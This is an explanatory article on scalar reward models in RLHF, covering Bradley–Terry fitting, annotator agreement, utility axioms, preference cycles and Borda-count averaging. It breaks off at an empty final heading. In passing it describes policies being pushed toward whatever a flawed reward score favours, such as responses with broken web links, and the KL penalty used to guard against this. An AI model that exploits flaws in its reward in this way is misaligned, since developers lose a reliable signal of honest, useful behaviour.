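# Scalar reward models in RLHF: collapsing many human preferences into one score, and why the score saturates

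## How human comparisons become one reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. People compare responses and pick the ones they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and gives each response to a prompt a single score. Training then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text around 2019. It became the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant after OpenAI released InstructGPT in 2022.

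In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert says the reward score compresses many things into one number, including helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the framing of the question. In Lambert's view, this compression made the optimisation tractable but is also the root of many biases in RLHF. A different problem appears during training. As the language model improves, its responses become closer in quality, and the reward model gets worse at telling a good one from a better one. Whether the compression causes this problem depends on how the score is produced and how training uses it.

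### Collecting the comparisons

The language model being trained is called the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version of the procedure used for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations (example responses) for about 13,000 prompts to get a starting policy. The contractors then ranked four to nine model responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses.

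For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn, and each choice between them counted as one comparison. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Comparisons are more practical than demonstrations because most people can tell which of two poems or explanations is better even if they couldn't write the better one.

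Annotators need some idea of what "better" means, so developers have nearly always given them a list of preference dimensions, the qualities by which to judge a response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), an OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts, labelers rated summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence as well as overall quality. The InstructGPT contractors later judged whether responses were helpful, truthful and harmless.

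The InstructGPT instructions told contractors how to trade off helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, truthfulness and harmlessness usually outranked helpfulness. A contractor could reverse that order only if one response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was outside high-stakes areas such as medical advice or loan applications. When the same team labelled the training data, however, it put helpfulness first. The two sets of labels therefore weigh the same three qualities differently, and it is impossible to tell from an individual label which weighting was used. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers far less guidance. It asked them to choose the "more helpful and honest" response in one task and the more harmful response in another, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour. It otherwise let them interpret those words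 for themselves.

Developers still state several aims for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the company's public description of intended model behaviour around five underlying values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, and reports OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that these values are "frequently in conflict". Lambert calls the link from specification to data to behaviour largely unaudited, because companies keep their RLHF pipelines closed.

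### Fitting the score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and attach a new layer that outputs one number. According to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the network first turns the prompt and response into a list of features, with 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 12,288 for GPT-3. The new layer then takes a weighted sum of them. The features may well hold information about accuracy, tone and danger separately, and only this last step reduces it to a single value.

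The weights come from fitting human choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Put another way, the score difference is the logarithm of the odds that a person will choose A. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all comparisons:

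loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The table gives example values. The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly one comparison pushes the two scores apart.

| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss | Push on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
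| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

During training, a pair that the reward model ranks wrongly by two points has more than seventeen times as much influence as a pair it ranks correctly by three. Training therefore mostly adjusts the scores of pairs the model gets wrong or finds close, and large score gaps stop growing unless nearly everyone agrees on the better response.

These probabilities match real choices reasonably well. Bai and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by score difference and counted how often people had chosen the higher-scoring response. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the results followed the sigmoid curve closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring response a little more often than the score difference predicted. The check covers only the range of scores in the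 study.

### What the score leaves open

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the data cannot determine their absolute level. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted probability the same, and the added constant can vary between prompts because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. A score of 4 for a recipe and 2 for a piece of tax advice therefore does not establish that the recipe is the better response. Developers choose the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero, and Stiennon and colleagues did the same with human-written reference summaries. Within one prompt, the size of the gap between two scores determines the predicted odds that a person will prefer one response to the other.

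The data also omit the reasons for a choice. Suppose one response to a medical question is accurate but curt, and another is warm but contains a small error. An annotator who picks the first may care about accuracy, dislike chattiness, or have missed the error and wanted something short. In all three cases, the data record only that the first response won. Anthropic's workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues used that only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Lambert describes the same practice across the field, where graded judgments are reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting. OpenAI's contractors also marked outputs for faults such as invented facts and harmful advice, but the InstructGPT loss uses only which response ranked higher.

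This matters most when one quality is easy to see and another takes work to check. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect much fact-checking, and they found that workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. Each such choice trains the reward model to score similar responses higher. It is a separate question whether one number could represent all the relevant qualities if the labels were perfect.

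### Turning the score into training

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Anthropic called this method rejection sampling and used it, most often with n = 16, to produce some of the responses that its crowdworkers compared.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an update to the policy makes some responses more probable and others less. The direction depends on a response's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected for its prompt. A response that scores 3 becomes more probable if the policy usually gets 2 on that prompt, but less probable if it usually gets 5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains an additional network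 to estimate the expected reward and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes in one step.

Developers rarely maximise the raw score. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy, π₀ the starting one, and β a number the developer picks. If training has made a response twenty times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.3 points. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, in nats (units of natural logarithm). The whole term is called the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for it. It makes the policy less likely to settle on a single kind of response, and it keeps responses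 close to those the reward model was trained on. Later experiments measured how well the penalty protects against a flawed score.

A small β can turn a modest majority among annotators into near-certainty in the policy. The policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point, people would choose the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, odds of about 2.7 to 1. A policy with β = 1 would produce the two at those same odds, but with β = 0.1 the odds become e^10, roughly 22,000 to 1. Real training runs stop well short of the exact maximum, but they move the policy in this direction.

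Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with PPO's extra network. For each prompt the policy generates a group of responses, 64 in that paper, and the group supplies its own standard of comparison:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and moves the KL penalty from the reward into the training loss. *DeepSeekMath* observes that the method suits scores that come from comparisons. Subtracting the group mean cancels any arbitrary constant the reward model added to the scores for that prompt.

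Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the gaps between scores, which carried meaning. Four responses with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 5 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 2.98, 3.00, 3.00 and 3.02 give the same advantages. Yet the Bradley–Terry formula implies that people would prefer the top response to the bottom one 98% of the time in the first group and 51% in the second. Because the policy receives an equally strong push in both cases, small errors in the reward model can decide which way it moves once scores bunch together. If all the scores are equal, the advantage formula gives zero divided by zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy updates, gives the usual remedy, a small constant that prevents the division by zero. The advantages are then all zero, and the group gives the policy no direction.

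### How far annotators agree

The reward score is based on human choices, and people often choose differently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking the best of four samples, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. According to the paper, many queries have no unambiguous right answer, especially when the responses are similar.

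Closer supervision improved agreement. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labelers, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two options, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. Anthropic, which did not select crowdworkers for agreement, found that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

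Agreement rates between annotators limit a reward model's measured accuracy, but the limit can be higher than the agreement rate. If two annotators from the same pool judge each pair independently and agree 72.6% of the time, a perfect predictor of individual choices would be right between about 73% and 84% of the time. The low end applies if some pairs are unanimous and the rest are coin flips, and the high end if every pair splits opinion 84 to 16. When OpenAI trained reward models with one group of labelers held out at a time, the models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. By this calculation, the models had either little or much left to learn, depending on how disagreement was spread across the pairs, which can't be determined from the agreement rate alone.

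Anthropic's 63% instead measures agreement between the researchers, who wanted a certain behaviour, and the crowdworkers, whose choices defined it. Bai and colleagues found that their largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A plausible reason is that fitting one score to many people's choices averages out individual mistakes. The comparison used only about 320 examples, which the team suspected were unrepresentative.

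More labels can average out random errors, but some of the inconsistency lies within individual annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the ratings each annotator gave to responses to similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. The typical annotator was inconsistent on more than half of these pairs in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of many language models, and on about a third in a second dataset, PluriHarms. Part of the variation may reflect real differences between the prompts, but the pattern was too common to blame on a few careless workers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which used people and language models together to recheck preference data, got much higher agreement with its verified labels by giving annotators clear protocols and relevant examples. Even so, it concluded that some preferences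 are inherently ill-defined or not universal, and questioned whether a single reward model can capture their full range.

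## When one number can represent several values

A single score can represent annotators' preferences only if those preferences have a certain structure, even if the annotators never make mistakes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions in a 1947 theorem about choice under uncertainty. According to Lambert, RLHF relies on this theorem to justify a scalar (single-number) reward.

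### The utility theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A policy is a lottery in this sense, because it produces each possible response to a prompt with some probability. Four conditions, called axioms, apply to a person's preferences between any lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: the person prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or finds them equally good.
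- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C, whatever the coin's odds.
- Continuity: if the person ranks A above B and B above C, there are odds at which a coin flip between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person who meets all four acts as if maximising the average of one number, called utility:

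utility of a policy = sum over responses of (chance of the response × utility of the response)

Conversely, anyone who maximises an average utility meets the axioms. Only the zero point and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary. If a reward model's scores were a person's utilities, that person would always prefer the policy with the higher average score.

The axioms allow a person to care about any number of things. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) discusses a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The theorem doesn't determine how many minutes of delay a small gain in safety is worth, but if the designer can settle all such questions consistently, one number can represent the answers. An objection to scalar reward therefore has to show that an axiom fails, not just that people have several values.

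Even when the axioms hold, the scores that RLHF learns need not be utilities. A gap between two Bradley–Terry scores measures how reliably people choose one response over the other, while a gap in utility measures how much the choice matters to them. Suppose 98% of people prefer an answer without a typo, though they hardly care, and 60% prefer one of two treatments of a subject that matters to them a lot. The fitted gaps are about 3.9 points for the typo and 0.4 for the treatment, so training on the average score would sacrifice the better treatment to avoid the typo. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a paper on an alternative to reward models, similarly concludes that maximising the score can conflict with people's preferences even when the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices perfectly.

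### Weighted sums and the trade-off frontier

The most familiar kind of scalarisation gives each quality a fixed weight and adds up the results. It can miss good compromises. Suppose a policy can give three responses to a prompt, with these scores out of ten:

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Lower of the two scores |
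|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 1 | 9 | 3.4 | 5 | 6.6 | 1 |

All three lie on the trade-off frontier, also called the Pareto front, because switching from any one to another improves one quality but worsens the other. Yet no choice of weights gives Y the highest score. If helpfulness has weight w and honesty 1 − w, then X scores 1 + 8w and Z scores 9 − 8w. At least one of them always scores 5 or more, while Y always scores 4. On a graph, Y lies in a dip below the straight line from X to Z, and weighted sums can select only the parts of the frontier that bulge outwards. In *LEMUR*, a method for learning several rewards at once, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) call the policies that weighted sums can select the convex coverage set.

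Scoring each response by its weaker quality picks Y and still gives one number per response. A learned reward model could in principle follow this rule. Its last layer only takes a weighted sum, but one of the features in that sum could track the weaker of two qualities. The dip in the frontier is therefore a problem for developers who score each quality separately and add the scores with fixed weights, rather than for scalar rewards in general.

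The answer changes if a person cares about averages over many responses. A policy that gives X half the time and Z half the time averages 5 on both qualities, which beats Y. Someone who wants the lower of the two averages to be as high as possible would choose this policy over always giving X or always giving Z. No score per response can represent that preference, because the policy's average score is midway between the scores of X and Z and can't exceed both. The preference violates the independence axiom, under which mixing X and Z should make no difference to someone who finds them equally good.

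### Responses that people cannot rank

Suppose someone asks whether to report a friend for a minor crime, and gets one response based on justice and another based on mercy. A reader may be unable to say which is better, and that is different from finding them equally good. Bowling and colleagues contrast this inability to compare with being equally happy with an apple or a banana, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on justice and mercy as values that may not be comparable.

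One way to tell the two cases apart is to improve one response slightly, such as by tidying the justice answer's prose. A reader who found the originals equally good should now prefer the tidier one, while a reader who couldn't rank them probably still can't. Scores can represent only the first reaction, because if two responses have the same score and one score goes up, that response must rank higher. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a critique of the field's assumptions, concludes that anyone who accepts rewards as a full account of goals has to deny that values can be incomparable.

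Comparison data tend to hide incomparability because annotators usually have to choose. Lambert's example is the eight-point scale behind early Claude models, which had no option for a tie. If annotators choose at random between incomparable responses, the Bradley–Terry fit gives both the same score, as it would for a true tie. Equal scores do no harm as long as the policy can still give either answer. But if the justice answer is slightly better written, it outscores the mercy answer, and training moves the policy towards it even though nobody judged justice the better approach. Bowling and colleagues point out that economists have developed versions of utility theory that do not assume completeness, starting with Robert Aumann in 1962.

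### Honesty as a priority or a limit

People often describe honesty as a value that comes before all others. Let A be an excellent honest answer, B a dull honest one and C a fabrication. Continuity requires odds at which a gamble between A and C is as good as B. If honesty has absolute priority, no such odds exist, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of C makes the gamble worse than B, and with no chance of C the gamble is just A, which is better than B. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) calls this kind of preference "Safety First" and proves that it violates continuity.

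Such preferences can still be represented with numbers. Hausner proved in 1954 that a person whose preferences satisfy the other three axioms acts as if comparing lists of numbers in order, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. If honesty is first on the list, helpfulness matters only when two policies are exactly equal in honesty.

Few developers would want a rule that literally always puts honesty before helpfulness. A language model assigns some probability, however small, to almost any string of words, so two policies will hardly ever have exactly the same chance of fabricating. Tiny differences in that chance would decide nearly every comparison, and helpfulness would hardly ever matter. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT sometimes let contractors prefer a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful. A large but finite penalty for fabrication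 can express that kind of preference. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 10 and each fabrication subtracts 1,000 points, one extra fabrication per hundred answers is worth accepting only if average helpfulness rises from 0 to 10.

A limit on the rate of fabrication is harder to express. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy that fabricates in at most 10% of its answers. Policy P averages 8 for helpfulness but fabricates 20% of the time, and policy Q averages 5 and fabricates 10%. The developer chooses Q because P exceeds the limit. Now suppose a cautious policy, which averages 2 and never fabricates, answers a random half of all prompts. Combined with P, it gives an average of 5 and a fabrication rate of 10%. Combined with Q, it gives 3.5 and 5%. Both combinations stay within the limit, so the developer now prefers the one with P, a reversal that independence rules out.

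Bowling and colleagues construct a similar reversal and an example in which a limit violates continuity. They conclude that such goals fall outside their definition of a goal. A developer could reply that the limit is sensible and the continuity axiom is too strict. In practice, training with a penalty on fabrication may still produce a policy that respects the limit, but the right size of penalty depends on which policies are available, so the developer has to find it by trial and error.

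### Criteria that outvote one another

Transitivity can fail when a person compares responses one quality at a time. Suppose an annotator scores three responses from 1 to 3 on each quality and picks whichever response wins on more of them:

| Response | Helpfulness | Honesty | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An annotator might compare responses on helpfulness, honesty and style, and prefer whichever is better on at least two of the three. If response A beats B on helpfulness and style, B beats C on helpfulness and honesty, and C beats A on honesty and style, the annotator's preferences form a cycle, even though each choice follows the same rule and involves no error. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with qualities in place of voters.

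The cycle arises because the annotator counts wins and ignores their size. B is two points more honest than A, but this counts for no more than A's one-point lead in style. An annotator who added the scores would find a three-way tie at 6. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would give totals of 2.2, 2.1 and 1.7, ranking A first, B second and C third. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, traces cycles to cases like this, where "different attributes dominate different comparisons".

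No reward model can reproduce the annotator's choices, since a score for A above B, B above C and C above A is impossible. What Bradley–Terry fitting does instead follows from the loss. Let a, b and c be the three scores, and suppose the data contain equal numbers of each comparison:

average loss = −⅓ × [log σ(a − b) + log σ(b − c) + log σ(c − a)]

The three score differences always add up to zero. Because the curve −log σ bends upwards, the average loss is lowest when the differences are equal, which means they are all zero. The best fit therefore gives all three responses the same score, with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, the same as assigning each result a probability of 50%. With equal scores, each response's win pushes its score up as much as its defeat pushes it down. A ranking of A, B, C with half a point between neighbours would predict two of the three results correctly, but its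 loss is higher, about 0.75, because it gives the third result too low a probability.

Equal scores provide no training signal. Best-of-n sampling has no basis for choosing, and GRPO gives all three responses an advantage of zero. If the policy only produces A or B for this prompt, the annotator would choose A every time, but the scores would not move the policy towards A.

Unequal amounts of data produce a misleading ranking, with the order determined by how often the developer sampled each pair. If the developer collects twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, the best fit puts A about 0.84 points above B, with C halfway between them. The scores therefore rank A above C and C above B, although the annotator always prefers C to A and B to C.

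Two papers give some reason to expect cycles among real responses. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a set of preferences if and only if they contain no cycles, and that under mild assumptions a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on policy training, argues that the huge number of possible completions makes cycles much more likely. But these results would hold even if there were only one cycle among millions of responses, so they don't establish how many comparisons a reward model would get wrong. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges a dispute, dating back to at least the 1960s, over whether individuals really have cyclic preferences, though a group can have them even if each member is consistent.

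Bradley–Terry scores can also fail to fit preferences that contain no cycle. If people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by about one point, so the formula predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time. If they actually choose A over C 75% of the time, the preferences are still transitive, but no set of scores fits all three percentages.

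### Models that allow cycles

A preference model avoids these restrictions by taking two responses and predicting which one a person would choose, without scoring either one separately. Comparing every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many responses, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced the General Preference Model, which reduces this computation by converting each response into a short list of numbers and computing every comparison from those lists.

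Two numbers per response are enough to represent the cycle above. If A, B and C are points on a circle, 120 degrees apart, and each response beats whatever lies less than half a turn ahead of it, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But this arrangement has no room for a fourth response, D, that beats all three, because A, B and C would all have to lie within the half circle ahead of D, and three evenly spaced points don't fit in a half circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) proves that longer lists of numbers allow such a D for some cycles, but that for any fixed length there are cycles for which it remains impossible. An ordinary reward model can represent D beating all three by giving D a high score and the others the same lower score.

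Huang and colleagues therefore combine the two approaches:

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term for the pair

The score r captures any overall ranking, and the cyclic term captures preferences that form a cycle, which no ranking can represent. In the worked example, each response's win and loss cancel out, so the scores are equal and the cyclic term alone accounts for the preferences. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the combined model did better than either Bradley–Terry or the General Preference Model alone, with a gain of 1.23% for the small Gemma-2B-it model. The gain is modest, which could be because cycles are uncommon in such data or because the benchmark rarely tests for them.

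Training also needs a new target, because a cycle has no best response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* and its successors look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For A, B and C, this means giving each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Whether this is an improvement depends on one's view of cycles. Bowling and colleagues argue that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences", and on that view three equal scores are reasonable. Equal scores still lose information for a developer who wants to predict what people will choose between A and B.

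### The reward hypothesis dispute

Reinforcement learning researchers have argued over the same question for agents in general. The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004, holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the separate claim that maximising reward could give rise to intelligence and its associated abilities. It also says that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", and treats multi-objective learning as a special case of a general problem. Sutton had been blunter in 2015, when he told critics of this position that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to their post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

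In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that weighted sums miss parts of the trade-off frontier and that strict priorities have no scalar form. They also argued that methods for lists of rewards are more general than scalar methods, not less, because a single reward is a list with one entry. They added that animals have many drives whose importance changes with circumstances. For example, food matters more to a hungry animal.

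The weakest of these objections is that the importance of each value changes with the situation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes the reward hypothesis but accepts that "multiplicity alone does not defeat" it, because a reward can depend on the agent's situation, including how hungry it is. A reward model's score likewise depends on the prompt, so the model can give accuracy more weight for a medical question than for a request for a joke.

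Vamplew and colleagues' practical argument is stronger. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can adjust quickly when priorities change, and its developers can see which trade-off led to a bad decision. Developers can't tell from a total score of 8 whether it came from high honesty or high helpfulness. This objection holds even if the total ranks every response correctly.

Bowling and colleagues tried to settle the dispute by finding the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience and add up over time. Under their assumptions, such a reward can represent a goal if and only if the goal meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth about time. The fifth axiom fixes how much a preference between two futures shrinks, if at all, when the same step is added before both. They accept that a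 list of rewards can express more goals than a single reward can, but point out that the extra goals all break at least one axiom. They answer the objection that people often behave irrationally by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone pursuing it.

Spelling illustrates why the fifth axiom matters. Suppose a text should use either British or American spelling consistently. If the reward for each word doesn't depend on the words before it, the rewards for the two consistent versions of a two-word text add up to the same total as the rewards for the two mixed versions, so the consistent versions can't both score higher than both mixed ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) identified failures of this kind and gave efficient algorithms for checking whether a Markov reward can express a given task. A reward model in RLHF usually avoids these failures because it scores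 the whole response at once. Bowling and colleagues confirm that the original four axioms are enough when the reward can depend on the full history.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, considered rules that rank policies by combining their expected totals on several reward functions. They proved that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as such a rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes strict priorities among the rewards, maximising the worst total, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, and maximising one total subject to a limit on another.

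Skalse and Abate argue that a reward has to rank imperfect policies correctly, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best one. They concede that for any deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. A defender of scalar rewards could say this is enough, since training needs only the best policy. But Skalse and Abate's argument seems right for language models, because developers deliberately stop training well short of the maximum reward.

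Part of the result does not apply to text generation. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where no two paths lead to the same state. In these environments, a reward can apply any transformation to a path's total score. They set the exception aside because using it normally requires detailed knowledge of the environment. Text generation has this tree shape because each new token extends a unique sequence, and the reward model can read the finished text. It can therefore score a response by its weaker quality or penalise a mixture of spellings. It still cannot express rules about averages across responses, such as the 10% limit on fabrication.

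Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat reward numbers as a notation that gets its meaning from the preferences it encodes. In their view, the theorems leave open which assumptions should connect reward numbers to preferences, and Bowling and colleagues' assumptions are one natural choice among several.

RLHF also depends on whether the people giving feedback meet the axioms. Lambert says that essentially none of the conditions hold, because preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can become intransitive in complex cases, and have many dimensions. Having many dimensions breaks no axiom, and a reward model can account for any context that appears in the prompt. Drift and framing are more serious. If an annotator prefers the short answer in the morning and the long one in the afternoon, or changes sides when the interface swaps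 their positions, the same two texts would need different scores each time. A reward model that reads only the prompt and the response gives them the same scores each time, so fitting has to settle on some average of the annotator's choices.

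## What the fitted score averages over

A reward model also has to average when annotators disagree or apply different criteria that the data do not record. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is hidden context because developers usually pool everyone's comparisons. The criterion the annotator had in mind and any momentary error of judgment are also hidden context. The Bradley–Terry loss determines how the score averages over hidden context.

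### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fit ranks responses by how often each one wins against a randomly chosen alternative. This average win rate is called the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century:

Borda count of y = average, over alternatives z, of the share of choices that favour y over z

The result follows from the slope of the loss with respect to each response's score, which is proportional to the response's predicted average win rate minus its real one. At the best fit the slope is zero, so the two averages match. Since a higher score means a higher predicted average, the response with the higher real average must have the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to a 1929 paper on tournament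 results by Ernst Zermelo.

The proof assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of every pair, and a score for each response that can take any value independently of the others. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists. Halpern and colleagues give a version for uneven sampling, in which the average win rate is weighted by how often each opposing response appears in the data.

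Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of annotators who prefer each response to each of the others, and the scores that best fit these shares when every pair appears equally often. A's score is set to zero.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
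| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to B and A to C, but the fitted model scores B highest because B wins every comparison with C. Under the fitted scores, only 37% of people would choose A over B, but 55% actually do. Optimisation magnifies this error. If A and B start out equally likely, the policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward with β = 0.1 makes B about 200 times as likely as A.

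If the developer never samples C, A leads by 0.2 points and becomes about seven times as likely as B, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. When the data includes all three responses, B comes first only if C makes up more than a tenth of the responses drawn for comparison. That share may be an accident of sampling, since a language model can produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but the developer then has to choose how to measure similarity.

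According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), one known failure of Borda voting is that it can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. B is still a reasonable compromise here, because everyone ranks it first or second while 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses, and that critics accuse it of rewarding blandness for the same reason.

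Small changes to data collection can change which response scores highest. Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is the Copeland voting rule. Under this rule, A comes first. Annotators can also change the result by lying. If the 55% report the ranking A, C, B, then B's average win rate falls to 0.45 and C's rises to 0.50, so A wins with 0.55.

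### How much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants that could mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour the response that omits them, so the reward model learns to score the response that mentions them lower.

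Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, the comparisons would still split 80 to 20, but mentioning the grants would lower average utility by 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average utility from such data. They also find that the fit does rank responses by average utility, under mild conditions, if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, as careless mistakes might. They warn that giving more weight to strong feelings can mean catering to the people with the most extreme preferences.

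*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the fitted score as the utility of a "mythical" representative user, and measures the harm to real users as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the policy achieves. Halpern and colleagues report worst-case bounds on this ratio in terms of η, which measures how sharply annotators' choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, always giving the response with the highest Borda count can produce a ratio of about η or more. Nash learning, which can handle cyclic preferences, keeps the ratio to about η/2. No method can guarantee a lower ratio from one comparison per annotator. Typical losses could be much smaller than these bounds.

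### Arrow's theorem and the axioms for reward learning

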